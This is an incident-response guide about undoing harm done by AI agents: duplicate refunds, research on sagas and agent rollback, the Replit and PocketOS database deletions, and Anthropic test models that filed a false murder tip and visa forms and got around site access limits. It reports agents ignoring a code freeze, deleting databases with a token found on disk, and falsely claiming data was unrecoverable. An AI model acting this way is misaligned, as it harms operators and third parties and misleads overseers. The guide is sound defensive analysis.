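The 15 refunds with no payment in the export may still have been paid, because the processor's records may lag behind. Responders should ask the processor whether each original attempt has ended and whether it could still go through. Until they have an answer, they should count these refunds as unknown.

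Holding a refund as unknown means that nobody pays it again, cancels it or records it as failed, and the money should stay reserved. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling business agents, keeps counting an action with an unknown outcome against the spending allowance. It changes "unknown" to "committed" only when it finds a matching record of the completed action. The developers have tested this step only with scripted answers, and the system does not yet recover fully from crashes.

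Stripe's rule for its first interface is to stop retrying with either the old key or a new one after 24 hours. The company should then retrieve the payment record, inspect the original request and check the notifications Stripe sends about completed operations. If it still cannot establish what happened, it should contact Stripe's support before repeating the payment.

### Making the corrections

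Suppose the processor confirms that the 15 original attempts have ended without a payment. The company now sends those customers new payments, each with a new key. The old keys may no longer work, because Stripe stores a 500 error under the key and returns it on every retry for as long as it keeps the key. The company should save each new key before sending the payment, so that it can retry with the same key if the new payment also times out.

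A person has to approve these payments, but approval is useful only if that person has evidence about the first attempt. In a test of *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents, the agent crashed just after an outside service had completed an action. The system paused because the result was unknown, and no duplicate appeared during the pause, but when the caller then requested a retry, it produced a duplicate in all six runs. The ticket seller's approval screen should therefore show the original approval, every attempt with its key, and the processor's response. A $600 spending limit on the correction run would cap the damage from a matching error.

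The three unmatched payments need investigation. The transcripts show that the agent copied the wrong customer number, so the intended recipients are among the 15 who received nothing. The mistake therefore appears in two rows of the table, as an overpayment and as a debt.

After the company pays the 15 customers and the five pending refunds settle, the processor shows 503 payments worth $20,120. The gap between the ledgers has grown from $120 to $920, even though every customer has now received at least the right amount. Staff who judged progress by the totals would think the correction had made things worse.

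For each of the remaining 23 payments, the company must either ask for the money back or decide that $40 is not worth the effort and the annoyance to the customer. Either way, it records the reason beside the payment. The ledgers may never agree to the dollar, but responders can close the reconciliation once each difference has an explanation and somebody has accepted any loss.

### Compensation and sagas

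Returning an overpayment is an example of compensation, a new action that offsets an effect the company cannot undo. The idea comes from database research. Some database operations take so long that locking all their data until they finish would hold up other users. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing such an operation into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. The system guarantees that either all the transactions finish or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

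For example, a saga may have three transactions, T₁, T₂ and T₃, with C₁ and C₂ as the compensating transactions for the first two. If T₃ fails, the system runs:

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

Other programs and people can see the result of T₁ as soon as it finishes and may act on it before C₁ runs. So compensation doesn't restore the earlier state the way cancelling an unfinished database transaction does. A customer who received a refund by mistake may already have spent the money.

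Some of an agent's effects are easier to undo than others. The ticket seller can reverse a "refunded" mark in its own order database by restoring the field's earlier value. It can only offset a refund payment that has settled, because the bank statement will show both the refund and its return. If the agent emailed one customer's personal details to another, the seller can send a correction and ask the recipient to delete the message, but it can't reverse or fully offset the disclosure, because the recipient may have read it. Whether other effects can be undone depends on the circumstances. A deleted database is recoverable if a usable backup exists, and correcting a false form may depend on the office that holds it.

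*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard declaration of these properties for each tool an agent uses. The declaration covers the inverse action, who has the authority to restore the earlier state, what compensation costs and how long the option remains open. That time limit can determine what responders do first. If a duplicate refund is still pending, the processor may allow the company to cancel it, but after it settles the company has to ask the customer to return the money.

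The order of compensating actions matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent wrongly pays a refund into a customer's account with the ticket seller and then closes the account. The company has to reopen the account before it can take the refund back. This is why a saga runs its compensations in reverse. When several agents act at once, reversing the order may not be enough. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

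A compensation is also an external effect, so it can fail or time out. The customer's card may have expired, or the processor may accept the counter-payment without returning a receipt. Each compensation therefore needs its own key and proposal record, and must be included in the next comparison of the ledgers.

Sagas also depend on the system knowing which transactions failed. If T₃ timed out but actually went through, running C₂ and C₁ would undo the first two steps and leave the third in place. Responders should therefore establish which transactions went through before running any compensating ones.

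### What research on undo for agents has tested

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for building undo into the software that runs agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action beforehand. For each call to an outside service, GoEX looks up a reverse call in a table. If there is none, it has the model write one. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves. For databases, GoEX can keep a transaction open until the user accepts the result. For actions with no reverse, such as sending an email, it limits in advance which services the agent can use. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of how often the generated reverse calls work.

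*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to groups of agents that plan a task together. The system pairs each operation with a compensation and records the application's data, the history of operations and the dependencies between them. When something fails, it uses the dependencies to decide which operations to compensate and in which order. Separate agents check the plan because a model is poor at finding its own errors.

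SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensations and their arguments. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves more of this work into ordinary code. RAC logs every tool call. After an error it first retries, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally works backwards through the log to compensate. Developers can specify that "cancel flight" compensates "book flight", and a model fills in the pairs they leave out.

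In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent should then have cancelled the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while two ordinary agents failed every time. None of the four systems succeeded in any of three runs with the stronger model GPT-5.4. In another test, without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. If these had involved real payments, each could have been another transaction to reconcile.

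These comparisons are small, and Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM because they could not get the published code to run properly. RAC also has limits that matter for refunds. It treats a tool with no known compensation as having no side effects, so it could report a successful rollback while a payment remained in place. If a compensation fails, the published procedure stops with an error, which may leave earlier actions uncompensated. RAC's log marks a call that returned an error as failed and has no separate status for an unknown outcome.

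RAC also rolls back everything the agent has done. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly treats a whole task as one unit, and undoes or compensates its intermediate effects if the task doesn't succeed. This works for a trip whose flight is useless without the hotel, but it makes no sense for the ticket seller, which would have to reclaim 440 correct refunds because 20 others were duplicates. When payments are independent, as these refunds are, each one should be its own unit.

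Restoring the agent to an earlier state can also cause duplicate refunds. If the saved state dates from before a refund, the restored agent has no record of sending it and may send it again. The ACRFence system keeps a log of irreversible effects and checks it when the agent restarts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the evidence for ACRFence consists of demonstrations of the problem and a prototype. It also concludes that none of the recovery systems it compares removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services.

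*Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to prevent the need for undo. It holds back an agent's external effects until it has checked the whole sequence of actions. A similar delay would have let the ticket seller compare the 480 proposed refunds with its approvals and catch the three wrong customer numbers. It would not have prevented the duplicates, which arose after the refunds left the company.

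There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Sah and colleagues made some of the best measurements, but their main study used two small models and simulated services. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a reply went missing, they recovered in 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete, and simple retries caused duplicates in 53.3% of trials.

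Failures in the middle of an action were harder still. On four tasks that an error interrupted halfway, simple retries, idempotency keys and a local log all failed every time. Checking the outside system first raised recovery to 26%, but all the successes were on one task. On the other three, the agent could not see the partial change or had no permitted way to repair it. Sah and colleagues did not test sagas, or what happens when a compensation fails. A company that relies on automatic compensation should therefore make it fail in a drill and check that someone who can contact the processor is alerted.

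## Two deleted databases: restoring what an agent destroyed

The ticket seller could compare two sets of records because both had survived. When an agent deletes a company's database, responders instead have to find another copy or rebuild it from records in other systems. Two companies faced this problem, in July 2025 and April 2026. Both recovered their data, although each at first had reason to believe it was permanently lost.

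In the first case, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for creating and hosting software. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, and SaaStr later published its own account of the incident. In the second case, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, described the deletion a day after it happened.

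In the table, a token is a credential for giving commands to Railway, and a volume is a unit of disk storage.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Building an app, under orders to make no further changes | Routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of the service |
| Authority | Direct access to the live database | A token from an unrelated file, valid for the whole Railway account |
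| Destructive action | A database command that wiped live records | One call that deleted a volume, in nine seconds |
| Time to notice | Apparently within a day | Less than ten minutes |
| Apparent loss | Records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The live database and all recent backups |
| Recovery | Lemkin used Replit's rollback function | Railway restored the data about two days later |

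### The rollback that was supposed to be impossible

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated it to the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. The agent could reach live data because the development and live versions of the app shared a database, which SaaStr had not realised.

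When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran "npm run db:push", which developers normally use to update a database's structure to match the code. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes the agent's later admission and Lemkin's posts about what followed. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

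Replit's public guide, which The Stack quotes, already gave the correct answer, that a rollback also reverses database changes. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had explained how this worked two months before the deletion. Replit's database supplier, Neon, kept a history of all data changes, typically for up to seven days, so Replit could return a database to any moment in that period. If Lemkin had believed the agent for a week, the history needed to restore his database might have expired.

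Responders should therefore look up recovery options in the provider's current documentation, because those options change. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. A live database needs a separate restore to a chosen point in time. Repeating Lemkin's rollback today with the default settings would restore the old code but leave the database empty.

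A rollback can also remove evidence. Replit's rollback returns the agent's conversation and memory to their earlier state, so the messages about the deletion disappear from the current session. Users can roll forward again, but if they do new work after a rollback, the later checkpoints end up on a separate branch of the history. Responders should export the conversation before rolling back.

### How one call removed the volume and its backups

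On Friday 24 April 2026, the PocketOS agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for a token and found one that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. It then sent Railway a "volumeDelete" command with the identifier of the volume, which held the live database.

Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and explains that Railway stored those backups on the volume itself. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a cascading delete, in which removing one item also removes the items that depend on it. Abdelwahab says this made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Either way, PocketOS could no longer see or use any recent backup, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old.

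Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab implies that the recovered data came from these backups.

PocketOS did not have this data on Saturday, when drivers were arriving to collect their rental cars. It restored the old copy and spent the day helping its customers reconstruct three months of bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up since January or February were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still charging them.

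Reports differ on how much data PocketOS ultimately lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident list, mentions significant data loss, and Crane's first post describes the reservations as gone. Both descriptions fit the situation on Saturday. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

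As far as the two companies' statements show, all the data was therefore recovered. Crane's confirmation is especially credible because Crane had publicly attacked Railway the day before and had every reason to mention any missing data. The often-quoted 30 minutes is the time from Cooper's contact with Crane to the restoration, but the data was missing for about two days.

### Restoring the data

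To restore a database, responders first stop all programs from changing it. They revoke the agent's credentials, as OpenAI did with its package service, and pause scheduled jobs. They should also pause billing, which would otherwise run on incomplete records. A rental firm can't close for the weekend, so staff should enter new bookings in a separate list and merge them later.

Responders should then ask the provider which copies it still has, before they restore, recreate or delete anything else. An attempted repair could overwrite a copy the provider might have recovered. Responders should also ask when each copy expires and have the provider suspend any automatic deletion.

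Responders should ask about disaster backups by name, and should not treat the first reply from support as final. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported on Railway's support forum that they had deleted the wrong live volume with the same command. They asked for any copy, including a backup from Railway's own infrastructure. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. It isn't clear whether Railway could have recovered that volume. PocketOS waited more than 30 hours without a definite answer, then got its data back half an hour after reaching the chief executive. A runbook should name someone at the provider who can search for such copies, because a small company cannot rely on a post going viral.

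If a copy exists, responders should restore it beside the current database without replacing it. Neon's system, for example, creates a branch, which is a separate database that starts from the data at a chosen moment, and connects a temporary version of the app to it. Staff can try the app and check the data without affecting the live service. If the copy is incomplete or from the wrong hour, they can discard it and try another.

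The restored copy may be older than the incident, as it was at PocketOS, and staff then have to reconstruct the missing data from independent records. Suppose a driver booked a car for that Saturday. Stripe might show a payment of $180 on 10 April, the calendar might show a pick-up at 9:00, and the confirmation email might list a compact car with a child seat. None of these records would show that the driver had since phoned to ask for a van. Staff should also look for refunds, because a payment followed by a refund probably means a cancelled booking. They can match payments to customers with the procedure from the refund case, but more of the matches will likely be uncertain because the shared identifiers may have disappeared with the database.

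Staff should mark every rebuilt entry with its sources, the date and the name of the person who entered it. In the PocketOS case, when the original data came back on Sunday, the bookings that staff had rebuilt on Saturday duplicated the originals, while any new bookings made that weekend existed only in the temporary database. Marks let staff discard the duplicates and keep the new bookings without examining every booking again.

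Customers should check the restored data before the company relies on it. A rental firm can compare the restored list of the coming week's pick-ups with its own notes, and drivers can confirm bookings found in only one source. Comparing the number of records before and after is a weaker check, particularly when an agent has been writing to the database. LatestLY reports that the Replit agent had made up 4,000 users, and a restored copy with the right number of rows could still contain invented people.

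To switch over, staff stop new entries for a few minutes, add the bookings from the temporary list to the restored database and connect the app to it. They should restart billing only after matching each paying customer to an account. They should keep the damaged database and the transcripts until the investigation is over.

### The agents' confessions

After each deletion, the agent wrote an admission of fault. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of what it had done, it answered 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive action nobody requested, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

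Both admissions are testimony, and other records easily confirm some of what the PocketOS agent wrote. Railway's account includes the deletion command, and the saved conversation should show whether anyone asked for it. Responders with these records do not need the agent's admission to establish what happened.

The PocketOS agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This claim is worth checking against the reasoning text from before the command. If the same assumption appears there, the explanation becomes much more credible. If it doesn't, the model may have composed a plausible reason to answer Crane's question.

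Other parts of the admission are less accurate than they sound. The only rule about destructive actions that the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway's interface is not a git command. A sensible person would have extended the rule to cover it, but a team that accepted the admission without checking it would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear prohibition, and might overlook a gap in its own instructions.

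The passage that Crane published also leaves out some of the most important causes: the token, its authority over the whole account, and the storage of backups with the data. If PocketOS had based its repairs on the confession, it would have rewritten the agent's rules and left the token in the file.

Lemkin's questions probably influenced the Replit agent's answers. He asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, so the agent could make the whole admission just by agreeing, which it did. The word "panicked" is common in human accounts of mistakes, so the agent's use of it isn't evidence of what went on in the model, and the score of 95 doesn't measure anything.

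An agent's admission of fault does not make its other statements more reliable. The Replit agent correctly reported that it had deleted the data, but wrongly said that nobody could restore it. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Lemkin as saying that, knowing this, he would have challenged the claim. A false claim that recovery is impossible is especially dangerous because people who believe it stop looking for retained copies, which expire in the meantime.

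SaaStr describes the false claim as deception. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, which would explain a wrong answer without any attempt to mislead, but would not explain the fictional users. Responders could test Masad's explanation by resampling the agent from just before its claim, with and without the rollback guide in its input. If the agent stopped giving the false answer when it had the guide, that would support Replit's decision to make it search the documentation, but would not show why it had asserted something it had no way of knowing.

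### The dispute over responsibility

Crane and Cooper gave explanations that lead to different repairs. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Cooper described the agent to Leib as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything.

The argument against the agent is that it went far beyond its task. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it took a key from an unrelated file to do so. Crane adds that PocketOS was paying for a leading model and had given it explicit safety rules, as vendors advise. On this view, Anthropic should train the model to stop when it meets an obstacle, and Cursor's software should require a person's approval before running a destructive command. Cursor already advertised guardrails of this kind. Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent.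 Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

Repairing the agent's behaviour would protect services that have no undo function. But a company can't be sure a model will follow an instruction every time, and Crane concludes that the systems the agent connects to have to enforce the limits.

Railway's best argument is that PocketOS left an account-wide token where the agent could read it. The command came with a valid token, and Railway's interface had always carried out such commands immediately, which customers' automated programs relied on. The only other backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On this view, the fix is to keep keys out of the agent's reach, give each key only the permissions it needs, and store a recent backup with a different provider.

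Crane replies that Railway never warned that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make it obvious which token to choose. They disagree about whether a safer choice existed. Crane wrote that every token had full authority, while Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Those options restrict where a token works. Crane was asking for limits on the actions it can perform, and Abdelwahab mentions none for these tokens. A project token for managing the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the live database.

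Railway's interface can be criticised because a person could reverse a deletion made in the dashboard, but the same deletion made by a program was irreversible. The forum report of 13 April strengthens this criticism because that user described making the mistake themselves, so a better-behaved agent would not have removed the hazard. Railway can answer that its documentation described the deletion as permanent, but it changed the interface anyway. It now delays deletions by programs, and deletions of the backups, by 48 hours.

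This is the most dependable of the repairs, because it works regardless of who sends the command or why. But a company that closes for a long weekend may not notice a deletion within 48 hours. The delay also applies only to whole volumes, so it would not help if an agent emptied the tables inside one, as the Replit agent did.

Replit supplied both the agent and the platform, so it could less easily blame others. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and, as NDTV reported, promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. SaaStr accepted some of the fault for assuming that the development and live databases were separate. Replit responded by separating them, and a published app now gets its own live database, according to Replit's documentation. SaaStr welcomed the change but pointed out that it still does not enforce a code freeze.

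A company can act without settling these disputes. It controls its own tokens and backups, so it can fix those on the first day while it presses its suppliers for delayed deletion and better approval checks. It should start with old tokens, because the PocketOS agent bypassed the interfaces with safeguards by using a token it had found on disk. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a newer Railway service that offers only a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But a safer interface alone will not prevent another deletion while agents can still read such tokens.

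## A false police tip and other forms: correcting records held by others

In the two database cases, the hosting companies held copies that could replace the deleted data. When an agent files a false form, it instead creates a record that should not exist, and that record belongs to somebody else.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness tip about an unsolved murder. It used PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about such cases. Anthropic had set the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

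### What the instructions left open

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, which begins "I may have information regarding this case" and claims that the writer saw someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

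Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to an account, give out personal details or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out sending forms in general. The model broke none of these rules if they are read literally. An invented tip deletes nothing, is free to send, and does harm only if somebody believes it.

Anthropic concludes from the transcript that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view. Whether the model was trying to mislead matters for repairing it but doesn't affect the correction, because the police received the same false statement either way.

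A ban on submitting forms would have covered this case, but it works only if the model recognises which click submits the form. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, and the model submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. It is safer for the software around the agent to block form submissions to any site that staff have not approved. This would also stop some harmless searches, because many websites send a search in the same way as a form.

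### Why the tip never reached detectives

When the police launched the site, they said tips would go to the department's Real-Time Crime Center and then quickly to the Homicide Unit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police launch website to help find suspects in unsolved murders* (2019). A spam filter caught this tip before it reached the center. The police have not explained why the filter rejected it. The site invites anonymous tips, so the blank name field alone is very unlikely to have triggered the rejection.

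This was a near miss for Anthropic only through luck, because it had no control over the filter. When staff found the submission in the transcript, they could not tell whether it was in a spam folder or a detective's case file, so they had to plan for the worse possibility. A false lead in a murder case could threaten an innocent person's liberty, so it belongs at level 4 on the severity scale in the first section until the police confirm that nobody has acted on it.

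### 81 days from the tip to the notice

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the automated testing process that had produced it. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. These dates come from the police statement reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) also reports that the notice came on Wednesday, which was 7 October. ITmedia gives 8 October, possibly because late morning in Philadelphia is already the next day in Japan. The police date is preferable because the police received the notice.

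The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection accounted for almost 90% of the delay, so even an immediate notice on 28 September would have arrived more than two months late. Anthropic's search of past tests had started with hacking tests and only later reached tests that were meant to have internet access. In those, staff looked first for incidents as serious as the July ones and then for less serious ones.

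That order made sense for finding break-ins, but it left false forms until last. A company can find these with much less work if its software logs every form an agent submits, with the address of the receiving site, and a person reads the list each morning. A murder tip line would stand out on that list but is easy to miss in thousands of pages of transcript.

### Visa applications, records requests and a practice form

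The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The report describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

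In one case, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. A practice form should therefore run on a machine that cannot reach the real site, and the test should end with an error if the copy breaks.

The US State Department reported that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the public form on its website. A department official said that there were 19 in August and one in May, that the department processed none of them, and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* (2026), a Vietnamese news report based on The Washington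 Post, adds that the applications were incomplete.

The total of 20 is well supported, because it comes from the department that received the forms. The year in which 19 of them were submitted is uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. If the earlier date is right, the applications went unreported for more than 13 months, and a search covering only the past year would have missed them. If the later date is right, the model submitted them after Anthropic had begun its search for this summer's incidents. It is also uncertain whether the visa forms and the practice form are the same case, because Anthropic did not name the agency whose form the research model submitted.

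Anthropic's agents also sent three public-records requests to Virginia's education department. WVTF's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia’s education department* (2026) reports that Anthropic alerted the department in September and that the department had fulfilled none of the requests. The department had been receiving many nonsensical requests, which staff could recognise by their generic names and fake addresses. It already asks for photo identification when it cannot verify a requester and will soon require identification from everyone.

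The identification rule responds to a large number of false requests, of which Anthropic's three were a small part. The rule still shows how false forms can affect people who had nothing to do with them. Aaron Martin, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, told WVTF that overly strict checks could discourage people from requesting information.

Anthropic rates all these cases as much less serious than its July incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having previously done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. The suspension will last until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic has also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

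This is broad containment for incidents that caused little damage, but it is reasonable. The models misbehaved in ordinary tasks, such as filling in forms and looking up data, so staff had no obvious group of dangerous tests to isolate. Anthropic reports that its new measures blocked all the reported cases when it reran them. The designers already knew about these cases, so the result does not yet show that the measures would catch a new one.

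### Why the operator cannot repair the record alone

A company can correct a wrong entry that its agent makes in the company's own database, but Anthropic had no access to the police tip records. The model had not created an account, so nobody could log in and withdraw the tip. A second message through the same form would have looked like another anonymous tip, and the filter might have sent it to the spam folder as well.

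The office holding a false record may not be able to delete it. Many public offices have to keep what they receive for a fixed period, and a police department may have to keep anything that relates to a murder case. It is often more realistic to ask the office to visibly mark the entry as false.

Only the recipient knows what happened after the form arrived. If detectives had received the tip, they might have questioned people on that street or compared the account with a genuine witness statement. Withdrawing the tip would not undo those steps, so the detectives would have to review each decision that relied on it.

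Some other cases in Anthropic's report need a different request. In an evaluation, Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. During a researcher's internal use, it accessed a state agency's paid data without paying. In the agency's case, the operator can delete its copy and offer to pay the fee, but only the agency can block that way of getting the data. According to ITmedia, Mythos 5 also used a website's own application to give the consent that the site required before releasing data. The operator should tell the site's owner that no authorised person had accepted the terms, and ask whether the owner still regards them as binding.

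### Correcting the record

A person should send the notices, because another agent could make another mistake. The steps are as follows:

1. Identify the recipient. The office that uses a record may not be the one that runs the website, so responders should find a named contact at each. They should not rely on the form that the agent used.
2. Send the exact submission, including the text, the webpage, the time, the network address it came from and any confirmation number. The time needs a time zone. The Philadelphia tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, which was 03:27 UTC on 19 July, so somebody searching a UTC log under 18 July would not find it.
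3. Ask the recipient to withdraw the record or mark it as false. If the agent used a name that may belong to a real person, ask the recipient to make sure that nothing remains attached to that person's file.
4. Ask whether anyone acted on it, and what they did.
5. Obtain written confirmation that identifies the record, its new status, and the person who changed it. This is the receipt for the correction.
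6. Trace onward copies. Each office that received the record should say where it sent it, and responders should contact those offices too, until no new ones appear.

In the police case, after Anthropic notified the department, it found the submission in its tip records, confirmed that the filter had marked it as spam, and established that nobody had forwarded it. Responders therefore had no further copies to trace, at least within the tip system. If the tip had passed the filter, they would have had to ask the Real-Time Crime Center, the Homicide Unit and possibly the prosecutors about copies.

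The notice should list each of the 19 visa applications separately. If it said only "about 20 forms in August", the department would have to guess which incomplete applications came from the model, and it might discard one from a real traveller. As in the refund case, responders should compare the number of submissions in their logs with the number the recipient finds. If the numbers differ, a form may never have arrived, or the recipient may not have found them all yet.

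### Early notice or a finished investigation

ITmedia reports that Anthropic informed the police after completing technical checks. It makes sense to check before contacting anyone, because a model may report submitting a form that never left the test machine, or the website may be a copy of the real one. Checking also makes it possible to send a specific notice, so the recipient doesn't have to search for the false record. If the agent sent several forms to one office, a single complete notice is easier to handle than a new message every day.

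A fast search can miss incidents. Anthropic's search in July, described in its alignment assessment, missed a fourth one. But by 30 July, before it knew of the fourth incident, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it had already identified. It could add the fourth case later, but it could not have undone a delay in contacting those two.

For a false tip, the recipient needs very little information to act. The transcript contains the text, the page and the time. Staff have to confirm that a real website accepted the form, which should take hours at most. They do not need to know why the model wrote the tip or how many other websites it visited. A first notice could be as short as this:

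> On 18 July at 11:27 p.m. Philadelphia time, one of our company's automated tests submitted the attached text through your tip form. The text is invented and there is no witness. Please do not act on it. We are checking whether there were other submissions and will write again by Friday.

A mistaken notice wastes a few minutes of someone's time at the police department looking for a tip, while waiting may leave detectives following a false lead for those nine days if the tip is in a case file. The police criticism of the delay is therefore justified. The tip did no damage, but Anthropic could not have known that when it decided to wait.

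Companies with many cases also need to decide whom to notify first. Anthropic alerted the Virginia education department in September, at least a week before it told the police about the murder tip, and it told the State Department on 8 October. Companies should start with whoever is most at risk of acting on the false information, which among these three was the police.

### Telling the public

*Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that the police issued their own statement on the morning of 9 October. Anthropic published its account later that day. A company that notifies a public body should expect that body to publish first and should have its own account ready.

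The Vietnamese report lists Google, OpenAI and Meta among companies that have reported similar incidents. In its Gemini case, Google told the affected organisations but did not at first tell the public. Telling these organisations first was right because they hold the records and can correct them. It also gives them time to repair a weakness before it becomes public.

Keeping an incident private for long hurts others, though, because a public account can prompt other developers to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic began looking for its own two days after OpenAI announced one. Public accounts also help recipients the operator has failed to identify, who can then search their records for similar forms.

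In October, Anthropic described the behaviour but withheld the names of most organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. This protects the organisations but makes the account hard to check. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation, said the disclosures were still insufficient and called for a deeper investigation of the causes. In Virginia, where the department declined to release the requests, Martin said the lack of detail made it difficult to understand what had happened.

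A company can usually publish the wording of a false form, the date, the model and the instructions without naming the recipient. It should withhold only details of flaws that an attacker could still use, and set a date for publishing those details.

### Which cases the reporting laws cover

Current laws on AI incidents concentrate on severe harm. The table summarises the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

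| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, or ten for a death and two for the widest or most disruptive incidents | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models | Without undue delay | In force |
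| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European duties would not cover the police tip, the visa applications or the records requests, because none of these forms led to a death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law. If police in an EU country had arrested someone because of an invented tip, the company would find it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report.

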